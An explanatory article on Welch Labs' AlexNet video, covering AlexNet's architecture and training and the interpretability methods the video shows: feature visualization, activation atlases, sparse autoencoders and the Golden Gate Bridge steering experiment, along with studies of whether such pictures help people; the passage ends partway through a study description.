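# The Welch Labs video on AlexNet, "The moment we stopped understanding AI"

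## What is the video, and who has watched it?

*The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024) is an educational video of just under 18 minutes, which the YouTube channel Welch Labs published on 1 July 2024. It is about AlexNet, a program that recognizes the contents of photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet in 2012 with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, according to Hsu's Computer History Museum article *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025). That year the program won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Stephen Welch, who makes the channel, uses AlexNet to explain how present-day AI works internally and why even experts have trouble saying what such systems are doing.

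### Neural networks, training and interpretability

AlexNet is a neural network, a program that computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 computes 1 − 3 = −2. Most modern networks then replace a negative total with zero, so this unit would pass 0 to the next layer. AlexNet takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers (how much red, green and blue there is at each point) and outputs a score for each kind of thing it can identify.

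Programmers decide how many layers there are and how they connect, but training sets the weights, which start out random. The network receives a photograph with a label, such as "tabby cat", and makes a guess. Backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and each weight moves slightly in that direction. One round changes almost nothing, so the network improves by repeating this over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains.

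AlexNet's labeled photographs came from the yearly ImageNet contest (ILSVRC), in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The usual metric was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct class was not among a program's five best guesses. Manning's *The AlexNet Moment* reports a top-5 error of about 15% for AlexNet, compared with about 26% for programs that relied on hand-designed measurements.

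A network whose weights were set by training can be accurate without anybody knowing why. Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained networks and tries to explain why they give the outputs they do. A Stanford course on the subject covers methods such as probing a model's internal signals and steering the model by changing them, and Welch's video includes a little of both.

### Stephen Welch and the channel

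Welch started the channel in 2014, out of frustration with the explanations of neural networks then on offer. Welch made one, posted it, and woke up the next morning to 1,000 views. The story comes from The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch*, a 2025 interview on a mathematics site. (Minus e to the power iπ equals 1, so the title reads "one to watch".)

In *Why Deep Learning Works Unreasonably Well* (2025), a later video, Welch describes trying to make videos full-time, not earning enough, and quitting in 2019 to work as a machine learning engineer. Welch slowly returned, starting on TikTok in 2022, and went full-time again in 2024, the year of the AlexNet video. Sponsors, posters, books and monthly supporters brought in about half of an engineer's pay that year.

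Welch told The Aperiodical that the channel is for keen high schoolers, college students, and anyone else interested who has some technical background. Welch aims to make one video a month, each around 20 minutes long and built on a single question. Welch films drawings on paper from overhead and mixes them with digital animation, much of it made with manim, a programming tool for animating mathematics. When the interviewer asked for highlights, Welch named an old video on imaginary numbers (the channel's most successful, and "a little embarrassing now"), one on Euler's formula, and one on how neural networks improve with scale. The AlexNet video is not among these or the recommended videos at the top of the interview.

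### What happens in the 18 minutes

Welch opens with an activation atlas, a two-dimensional map of what a network has learned, covered in small synthetic pictures. He turns to ChatGPT before AlexNet. As Medi relates in *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]*, a long written retelling, Welch follows a question through the chatbot step by step. ChatGPT splits the text into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers. Placed side by side, the lists form a grid, which passes through a stack of blocks that all do the same kind of arithmetic. GPT-3.5 has 96 of these blocks, and GPT-4 reportedly has 120. The last column of the final grid, converted back into text, is the next fragment of the answer. The program adds that fragment to the end of the text and runs the whole text through again, repeating this until it produces a signal to stop. No single block does anything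 a viewer would recognize as intelligence, which is the puzzle Welch wants to set up.

AlexNet also consists of repeated blocks, but it works on pictures, so a person can look at some of what it has learned. Welch shows the 96 kernels in the first layer, which are small grids of weights that slide over the image and score how well each patch matches the kernel. Many detect edges, and others respond to blobs of color. A kernel in the fifth layer responds to faces, although "face" was not one of the labels. The deeper kernels can't be viewed directly as pictures, so Welch shows the photographs that activate them most strongly, and then synthetic images that researchers optimized to activate them strongly.

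Just before its final answer, AlexNet reduces an image to a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. These numbers serve as coordinates that place the image at a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Images that are close together in this space, such as two photos of elephants, tend to share a subject even when their pixels have little in common. Directions in such a space can also carry meaning. In a network for faces, moving a point in one direction makes the face look older.

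The viewer can now understand the atlas from the opening. It flattens such a space to two dimensions and shows a synthetic image for each region, so zebras shade into tigers and tigers into leopards. In an atlas of a middle layer, the images vary with features such as the number and size of pieces of fruit. Welch then extends the idea to language with an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers raised the activations for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a chatbot until it began to identify itself as the bridge.

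The video covers the history last. Welch contrasts AlexNet with the 2011 contest winner, which used algorithms that experts had designed by hand, then traces AlexNet's roots to the artificial neurons of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in the 1940s, the perceptron machines of the 1950s, backpropagation in the 1980s and Yann LeCun's handwriting readers in the 1990s. AlexNet applied old ideas at a much larger scale. ImageNet provided 1.3 million labeled pictures, and graphics chips gave Hinton's team roughly 10,000 times the computing power LeCun had used. Welch follows the growth from about 60,000 weights in LeCun's network to 60 million in AlexNet and over a trillion in ChatGPT. He adds that for every unit researchers can match to a concept such as a face or a bridge, thousands of others respond to things that have no obvious name.

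I would not call this the natural order for a history lesson, but it suits a beginner.

Viewers see the strange pictures and learn how to read them before they hear about the contest and the decades of work behind it.

In the description under the video, Welch links the AlexNet paper, the original articles on activation atlases (2019) and feature visualization (2017), and Anthropic's 2024 paper with the bridge experiment. Welch also thanks Jason Yosinski, whose "Deep Visualization Toolbox" video inspired many of the visuals, and notes that the figures for GPT-4 are speculative. KiwiCo, which sells hands-on project kits for children, sponsored the video. Welch also sells prints of the atlas. The *Large Activation Atlas Poster* costs $45, and 15% of poster profits go to educational charities. The poster's images come from a different network, InceptionV1.

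Another copy of the description, in Video Highlight's *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]*, includes one erratum, prompted by a viewer named Chris A. At 1:40, Welch should have said that ChatGPT's new word fragment is added to the end of the original input. The slip is small, but it concerns the main thing to know about how a chatbot writes. For each new fragment, the model processes the question again, together with everything it has written so far.

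### Views, minutes and learning

An undated saved copy of the Welch Labs video page shows 342,468 views. This is a minimum, since it excludes later views and views of the clips of about a minute or less that Welch Labs released around the same time, such as "Alexnet in 60s" and "How AI models see the world".

A view can last a few seconds or the whole video, so minutes watched are a better measure. If all 342,468 views had lasted the full 17 minutes 38 seconds, they would total about 6.0 million minutes. Marcus Abramovitch tries to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and he assumes, based on conversations with creators, that the average viewer watches 33% of a video. That would make the total about 2.0 million minutes. One creator replied that viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of theirs, and at that rate the total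 would be 2.4 million. Abramovitch puts the entire channel of Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber, at 31.6 million viewer-minutes over about ten years, roughly 16 times the 2.0 million estimate for Welch's video.

YouTube's figures measure exposure rather than learning. A viewer who had the video on while cooking adds as many minutes as one who understood embeddings. Abramovitch tries to correct for this by multiplying the minutes by three factors, for the quality of the audience, how well the message gets across, and how closely the message matches the funder's values. But these are personal judgments, and people disagree widely about them. Abramovitch rated one creator's work at 0.2 or less, while the creator's own estimate for the YouTube part was 2.7. Finding out what Welch's viewers learned would require testing them before and after they watched.

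The available evidence is testimony from viewers. Among the twenty or so comments on the stored page, one viewer with ten years in the field said they had never heard the subject described so clearly, and another said the visualizations helped them finally understand layers and activations after years of struggle. A third called the live activation maps "life-changing". Much of the rest is praise for the scissors and cardboard, the editing and the delivery. This is weak evidence, because most people who comment under a video liked it, but the commenters do single out seeing the activations move.

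One learner's notes, under the heading *The moment we stopped understanding AI (AlexNet)*, are more useful because they contain mistakes. The learner explains the geometry correctly: a kernel's output works as a similarity score, and neighbors in the embedding space share a concept. But the learner gets some of the history wrong, crediting the synthetic images to the AlexNet paper when they come from later research. The learner also attributes the slow years of neural networks to a lack of computing power for "unsupervised learning" (learning without labels), whereas AlexNet learned from labeled photographs.

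### A way into interpretability

The video introduces the research field mainly by explaining what parts of a network respond to. It explains much less about how the weights produce those responses. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out a network's internal procedures, studies this. Another channel had released a complementary video on that subject two weeks earlier. In *Rational Animations' intro to mechanistic interpretability*, Writer (2024) presents research that recovered visual processing algorithms from the weights of InceptionV1.

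Welch returned to the subject within six months in Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024), released on 23 December. It covers a difficulty that AlexNet's face kernel can hide, which is that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers proposed in 2022 that such models pack more concepts into their activations than they have units, an idea called superposition. Welch explains sparse autoencoders, additional networks that researchers train to separate the mixed concepts, and shows how fixing one of the recovered concepts at a chosen value changes what a model writes. The "dark matter" of the title is the researcher Chris Olah's name for the concepts that must be in the model but that nobody has managed to extract.

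Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), from 20 December 2025, takes a much smaller network and goes all the way down. Its task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network merely memorizes its training examples. Much later it starts getting unseen sums right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues found out what had happened in between. The network had learned to represent the numbers as sines and cosines, and to combine them through an identity from school trigonometry:

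cos(x)cos(y) − sin(x)sin(y) = cos(x + y)

Products of waves for the separate numbers thus give a wave for their sum, and waves repeat like a clock. The researchers also showed that this structure was forming while the network's test results were still poor. Welch then turns to a rare success in a full-size model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Anthropic's researchers traced how the model determines when to break a line of text. The model represents its character count as a position on a curve in six dimensions. This is the video to watch next for someone who liked the AlexNet one and wants to see what a real explanation of a network looks like.

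Welch returns to embeddings in *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*, a guest video he made for 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's mathematics channel. He feeds two self-portraits, one with a hat and one without, to CLIP, a model that places pictures and words in the same space. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a direction, and the closest match among a few hundred common words is "hat", followed by "cap" and "helmet". The ranking is more impressive than the similarity score, which is only 0.165 out of a maximum of 1.

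There is little evidence that the AlexNet video has drawn people into the field. People tend to recommend the channel as a whole. A personal list called *youtube channels* (2026) rates Welch Labs highly for the "why" of the mathematics, and *Detailed Explainers (Videos)*, a directory of AI videos, was compiled by a self-described big fan. The first five resources in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, the interpretability unit of an AI safety course, do not include the video. On OpenAI's community forum, the thread *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI* is about a different Welch Labs video. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they liked or watched, all of them named Robert Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Nobody in the stored comments under the AlexNet video reports anything like that.

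## How does AlexNet work, and what did it learn?

AlexNet uses eight layers of learned weights to turn a photograph into 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in the ImageNet contest. The first five layers are convolutional, which means they slide small kernels across a grid of numbers. In the last three, which are fully connected, every unit takes every number from the previous layer as input. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the design in enough detail to follow one photograph through the whole network.

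Given a picture of a leopard, the program shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels long, cuts out the central square, and subtracts from each pixel its average value across the training photographs. It then takes a patch of 224 by 224 pixels from the square. Each pixel has three color values, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

### Convolution in the first layer

A convolutional layer lays a kernel over a patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds up the products to get a dot product. It then adds a constant, the bias, which training also sets. The layer repeats this calculation as it moves the kernel across the grid, and the results, arranged by position, form that kernel's activation map.

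Here is a made-up kernel for vertical edges, with two patches in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright:

```
Kernel         Matching edge    Edge turned by 90°
-1   0   1     0   0   1        0   0   0
-1   0   1     0   0   1        0   0   0
-1   0   1     0   0   1        1   1   1
```

On the matching edge, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the dot product is 3. On the turned edge, the top two rows give 0 and the bottom row gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the dot product is 0. An edge with its bright side on the left would score −3, which the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), turns into 0. The activation map is therefore bright only where the image has an edge with its bright side on the right.

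AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each 11 pixels wide, 11 high and 3 colors deep, that move across the image 4 pixels at a time. A kernel of width F that moves in steps of S fits across an image of width W in (W − F)/S + 1 positions. The paper gives an image width of 224, which would make 54.25 positions, but the number must be whole. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes for a Stanford course, uses 227 instead, which gives exactly 55, and suggests that Krizhevsky may have added three pixels of blank border without mentioning it. Each kernel produces a 55 × 55 activation map, so the 96 maps hold 290,400 activations.

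(The 2012 paper gives 253,440 for that last number, which happens to be 55 × 48 × 96, so somebody may have typed a 48 for a 55. The 2017 republication of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* has 290,400.)

Each kernel has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and one bias, so the layer has 96 × (363 + 1) = 34,944 learned numbers. It needs so few because it uses the same kernels at every position. If each of the 290,400 units had its own weights and bias, the layer would need 105,705,600, according to CS231n. Sharing weights assumes that a detector for horizontal edges that is useful in one corner of an image is useful in the others too, which suits photographs.

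### From 96 maps to 1,000 probabilities

Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. It shrinks each map by keeping only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 block. The blocks start 2 positions apart, so they overlap, and the first layer's 55 × 55 maps become 27 × 27. The network loses some detail about where an edge was but still records that there was one. The first two layers also scale an activation down when other kernels respond strongly at the same spot.

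The sizes below come from the paper, and the counts of learned numbers follow from them.

| Layer | Kernels or units | Inputs to each | Output before pooling | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,944 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,456 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,120 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,936 |
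| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,624 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 9,216 | 4,096 | 37,752,832 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4,097,000 |

AlexNet has 60,965,224 parameters, which the paper and the video give as 60 million. The convolutional layers hold only about 4% of them but do about 92% of the multiplications, because they use each weight at many positions. These layers also matter more to accuracy than their share of the weights suggests. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, the network's first guess was wrong about 2 percentage points more often.

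By the end of layer five, the leopard is a stack of 256 small maps. Pooling cuts each to 6 × 6, which leaves 9,216 numbers for the fully connected layers. Layer eight outputs a score for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

p(class i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_1000))

With only three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. AlexNet gets its final answer by averaging the probabilities from ten versions of the photograph: the four corner patches, the center patch, and the mirror image of each. For the leopard in the paper, its only other plausible labels were other cats.

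### Edges, colors and a face

The first layer learned to detect edges, blobs of color, and stripes at various angles. Krizhevsky and colleagues could print its kernels as pictures because each has three channels, for red, green and blue.

AlexNet was too big for one graphics card, so its creators put half of the kernels on each of two. The kernels on one card became mostly insensitive to color, while those on the other became mostly specific to it. This happened in every run, whatever random weights the network started with.

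The face detector in the video comes from a later paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015), which presents a program that displays every activation map live while a person moves in front of a webcam. In the fifth layer, map 151 of 256 lit up wherever there was a face, even when the face changed in size, pose or lighting. It responded to lions and a cat as well as people. Many ImageNet photographs contain faces, although ImageNet has no label for them.

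Their explanation is that a face is useful partial information. A network that has to tell apart many kinds of animals can use a face detector for all of them, and training strengthens whatever helps predict the final label. In the lecture notes *Looking at activations*, Fleuret adds that the labels contain no information about where anything is in a photograph. The network learned to locate a part that many classes share from labels for whole images.

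I find the webcam test more convincing than a gallery of photographs. The nine training images that activate map 151 most strongly all show human faces, so a researcher who saw only those would have called it a human face detector and missed that it also responds to cats and lions. However, the network tested was a near copy of the 2012 AlexNet, with one step in a different order. Map 151 is also unusually easy to name. Yosinski and colleagues found other maps in layers four and five that respond to text, flowers and fruit, but Fleuret warns that a single map usually has no clear meaning, because the network spreads its information over many.

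### The distance between two elephants

The 4,096 activations of layer seven are the embedding that the video describes as a point in space. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested it by measuring the ordinary straight-line distance between the points for two images, a and b:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₄₀₉₆ − b₄₀₉₆)²)

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" shows five test photographs, each beside the six training photographs whose feature vectors in the network's last hidden layer were closest to its own. The closest matches for an elephant were other elephants, and those for a dog were other dogs, in a variety of poses. Comparing their raw pixels in the same way would generally not have put these pictures close together, so the network must have discarded much of what made them different and kept what they had in common.

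The video reports this correctly. The paper shows examples, with more in a supplement, but doesn't measure how often the neighbors show the right thing. The distances may also be unreliable for some pictures. When Yosinski and colleagues pointed their webcam at scenes with none of the 1,000 classes in them, camera noise alone noticeably changed the activity in the last three layers, while the fifth layer was much steadier.

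### Six days of training and the contest result

The training set had about 1.2 million labeled photographs. AlexNet went through it roughly 90 times, adjusting its weights after every 128 images, for a total of about 840,000 adjustments. Training took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu, and Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the design and retraining.

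With 60 million weights, AlexNet was at risk of overfitting, which means memorizing the training images and doing poorly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main remedies. First, they trained on random 224 × 224 patches of each picture and their mirror images, which multiplied the number of distinct examples by 2,048, though many were nearly the same. They also varied the colors slightly. Second, they applied dropout, a then-recent technique, to the first two fully connected layers. Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a probability of one half during training, so that no unit can depend on particular other units. It roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

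The winning top-5 error of 15.3%, against the runner-up's 26.2%, came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them had first trained on the entire ImageNet collection of the time, 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The network described above had an error of 18.2% on its own, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered the error to 16.4%.

The single network accounts for 8.0 of the 10.9 points between the winner and the runner-up. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, which makes the official comparison fair and the single network's lead more impressive. But top-5 error is a lenient measure, and the single network's first guess was wrong 40.7% of the time.

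### Was it only a matter of scale?

Welch Labs attributes AlexNet's success to scale, and most of the figures in the video hold up. The video gives the number of images as 1.3 million, while the paper gives 1.2 million. This discrepancy originates with Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose abstract on the conference's website gives 1.3 million and also differs from the paper in its error rates and number of units. It doesn't affect the video's argument. A bigger omission is the 15 million extra images used to train two of the seven winning networks, although the single network was trained without them.

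The growth from 60 thousand to 60 million weights is right. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) gives 60,000 for LeNet-5, a network that read handwritten characters. The number of multiplications per image grew even more, by about 2,100 times. LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections, each requiring about one multiplication, and AlexNet's layer sizes imply about 724 million multiplications.

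The claim that AlexNet had about 10,000 times the computing power of the 1990s is believable but harder to check, since the AlexNet paper makes no such comparison. The figure could be about right for the speed of the chips, but it is probably too low for the total arithmetic done in training. AlexNet processed about 108 million images in training, counting repeats. For its total arithmetic to be only 10,000 times LeNet-5's, LeNet-5 would have had to process about 23 million images, or hundreds of passes through a collection of tens of thousands, the usual size before ImageNet.

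"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" largely agrees with the video about the cause. The prologue added in 2017 says that the deep networks of the 1980s lacked labeled data and computation, and the epilogue calls ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". Some historical evidence supports putting data first. Hsu notes that DanNet, a convolutional network from Switzerland that also trained on graphics chips, won four image-recognition contests in 2011. Those contests used smaller datasets, and the field did not change course.

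But a network this large was hard to train. In a test on a smaller dataset, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped function, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs. Dropout and the random patches kept the large network from memorizing its data. "Old ideas, made bigger" is a fair summary of the convolutions and backpropagation, but leaving out these other techniques is the most important simplification, because a network built without them would train slowly and overfit.

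### What the second layer reads

In the original 2012 AlexNet, each second-layer kernel is 5 × 5 × 48 and takes input from only the 48 first-layer maps on its own graphics card. The Welch Labs video incorrectly shows each of these kernels taking input from all 96 first-layer maps, treating them like the color channels of an image. Third-layer kernels do take input from all the maps on both cards, but kernels in layers four and five again use only the maps on their own card.

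It is still generally true that each layer treats the previous layer's maps as its channels, but the error matters to anyone tracing how the network builds its detectors. One card held most of the color kernels and the other held most of the colorblind ones, so a typical layer-two kernel could not freely combine the two kinds. The network could first do that in layer three. LeNet-5 had also restricted its connections, partly to save computation and partly to push different kernels toward different features.

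The mistake is easy to make because many programs called AlexNet do work the way the video shows. In *Does AlexNet Architecture match the paper definition?*, Pablo asked about the version in PyTorch, a popular programming library, and was told that it follows a later Krizhevsky design for a single graphics card, with 256 kernels where the original has 384.

AlexNet's original source code has been public since March 2025. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum, first asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020. Google owned the code by then because it had bought the three researchers' company, and the release took five years to negotiate. Part of the work was identifying the right version among many. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, confirmed in the museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) that this is the code behind the 2012 paper.

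## How are the pictures of a network's concepts made, and can they be trusted?

Printing a kernel's weights as a color picture works only in AlexNet's first layer. A kernel in layer three has 256 channels, and none of them is a color. To find out what a deeper kernel detects, researchers either search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most, or have a computer make an image that activates it as much as possible.

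To search for pictures, you run every photograph through the network, record the unit's activation for each one, and keep the nine or so with the highest activations. But features often appear together in photographs. If the top nine all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the face, the eyes or the fur. Making an image from scratch should avoid this problem, because the computer can draw eyes without the rest of the face if eyes alone activate the unit.

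### Optimizing an image

Making the image is called feature visualization. It uses backpropagation, as training does, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation, and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. "Argmax" means the x that makes the expression largest. The search for it, called gradient ascent, goes like this:

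1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the activation.
3. Calculate how fast a(x) − R(x) would rise or fall if each pixel got slightly brighter. This list of rates is the gradient.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the total, and go back to step 2.

A unit with two inputs and weights 3 and 4 has the activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose only inputs of length 1 are allowed, meaning x₁² + x₂² = 1. The input (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, and (0, 1) gives 4. The largest activation comes from (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. This input is the list of weights divided by its length, which is also 5. When the lengths are fixed, the dot product of two lists of numbers is largest when they point the same way, so the picture that most activates a first-layer kernel has the kernel's own pattern.

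Without the limit on length there would be no best input, because a longer input could always give a higher output. For example, (6, 8) gives 50 and (60, 80) gives 500. A penalty can replace the limit. With R(x) = 2.5(x₁² + x₂²), the gradient of the output minus the penalty is (3 − 5x₁, 4 − 5x₂). Starting from (0, 0) and moving a tenth of the gradient each time, the search goes to (0.3, 0.4), then (0.45, 0.6), then (0.525, 0.7), and approaches (0.6, 0.8). For a deep unit, the gradient changes in more complicated ways as ReLUs switch on and off, so nobody can write down the answer in advance, and different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

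In a real network, the penalty must also suppress noise, which is harder than keeping the numbers small. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that without a penalty, the image fills with noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. They don't fully understand why, though they suspect pooling and kernels that skip positions, both of which AlexNet has.

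One remedy is to penalize fine detail, for example by blurring the image at each step, but this also wipes out real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model. A feature visualization's appearance therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of penalty.

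A single picture can also show too little of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues examined a unit whose optimized image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they made several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, so fur texture seemed a better explanation. The photographs that activated the unit mostly fit that explanation, and one showed a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen and Yosinski, 2016) gives the example of a "grocery store" unit, which has to activate for both rows of produce and a storefront. An ordinary optimized image may show only one of these.

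### How to build an activation atlas

Welch's posters and the atlas that opens the video both depict InceptionV1, not AlexNet. InceptionV1 won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. The posters are named after two of its layers, mixed4c (about halfway through) and mixed5b (just before the final classification).

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built the atlases from a million random ImageNet training photographs. They ran each photograph through InceptionV1 and picked one random position in the layer of interest, away from the edges. The activations of all the layer's kernels at that position form a list of perhaps 512 numbers, which describes one patch of the photograph. (This matters for reading the atlas, which is a map of patches rather than of whole images.)

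A program called UMAP then laid the million lists out as points on a flat surface, trying to keep close neighbors close. The researchers drew a grid over the surface and averaged the lists in each cell. Finally, they made a synthetic image for each average by feature visualization. The target was now a whole list of activations, v, instead of a single unit, so they looked for an image whose own activations, h, made this expression large:

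(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. An image scores higher for activating the layer's kernels in the right proportions, as well as for activating them strongly.

In the mixed4c atlas, animal heads shade into fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. The atlas also has a region for people, although very few ImageNet classes are about people. The pictures in mixed5b are closer to the final classes. For example, sand and water are separate in mixed4c but have merged into something like a sandbar by mixed5b.

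UMAP has to put some points too close together and others too far apart when it flattens them onto a page, because 513 points can all be the same distance from one another in 512 dimensions, but only three can on a flat surface. The video points out smooth paths across the map, such as one along which pieces of fruit change in size and number. Carter and colleagues warn that they drew these paths on the finished map and don't know how the paths behave in the original space. Different UMAP settings can produce a different map, and a badly chosen grid can average away an important feature. Similar features have unrelated positions in two layers' atlases, so a viewer can't follow a concept from one poster to the other by position.

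### The baseball and the shark

An atlas can still reveal things about a network that nobody knew to look for. Carter and colleagues made one that compared the activations behind "grey whale" with those behind "great white shark". The shark side showed something that looked like a baseball among the water and fins. They guessed that the network was using the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

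Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a bigger baseball changed it to "baseball".

The researchers did the same with other pairs of classes, testing ten patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended wrong class in about 2 in 5 images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with one of random noise to rule out that it worked merely by covering something up. OpenAI, whose researchers collaborated on the atlases, reports that noodles in the corner of a frying-pan photograph fooled the network 45% of the time, apparently because it had learned to associate noodles with woks.

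This is good evidence that some of the atlas's pictures reflect how InceptionV1 classifies images. It is weaker evidence about the atlas as a whole, because the researchers chose which oddities to test. They acknowledge that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that some pictures lead to no effective patch, and that they tried only one network.

### Directions and the Golden Gate Bridge

Each average in an atlas combines many units, and such a combination is what people call a direction in an embedding space. If a layer has three units, its activations are a point in three dimensions, and the first unit is the direction (1, 0, 0). Any other combination, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), is also a direction, and the dot product of an image's activations with it measures how strongly the image activates it. When Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and optimized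 a picture for the sum, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool in Welch's later "dark matter" video, searches for useful directions automatically. It rewrites a list of activations e as a sum, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out as

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Each d is a feature's direction, each z is that feature's strength for the current input, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the z's to zero, in the hope that the few left over will each mean something to a person.

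Researchers can also change a strength z and see what happens. Suppose b is zero, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the strengths are 2 and 0.5. The activations are then (2.3, 0.4). Setting the second strength to 5 changes the activations to (5, 4), and every later layer computes with the new numbers.

Anthropic's researchers did this in 2024 with the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoder found millions of features in a middle layer, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active for text about the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. They fixed this feature's strength at ten times its highest observed value. Claude would normally say it has no physical form, but when they asked about its form, it answered that it was the bridge.

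A picture of a unit shows which inputs raise its activation, but not what the rest of the network does with that activation. A unit could respond perfectly to bridges and still have no effect on the output, because every later weight on it was zero. Changing the activation and watching the output tests whether the unit has an effect. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) build a method on the same distinction in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They break a network's behavior down by how much hidden units contribute to the output, and report that this reveals causes that activations alone can't.

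The bridge experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside anything the model normally computes. It shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not whether Claude relies on the feature in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. To learn that, researchers would have to remove the feature and see what got worse.

### Do the pictures help people?

A picture that explains a unit should let a viewer predict what else the unit will respond to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photographs,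 which the researchers had meant only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. Even with a single reference image, they were more accurate with a photograph (73%) than with a synthetic image (65%).

The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result, and experts did no better than beginners. The test favored photographs, since the new images were also photographs. It was also easy, because one of the two new images was among those that activated the kernel most and the other was among those that activated it least.

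The usual argument for synthetic images is that they separate the causes of a unit's activation from coincidences. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with part of the image covered by a plain square. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where it lowered the activation least. The participants, 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers, had to say which copy activated the unit more.

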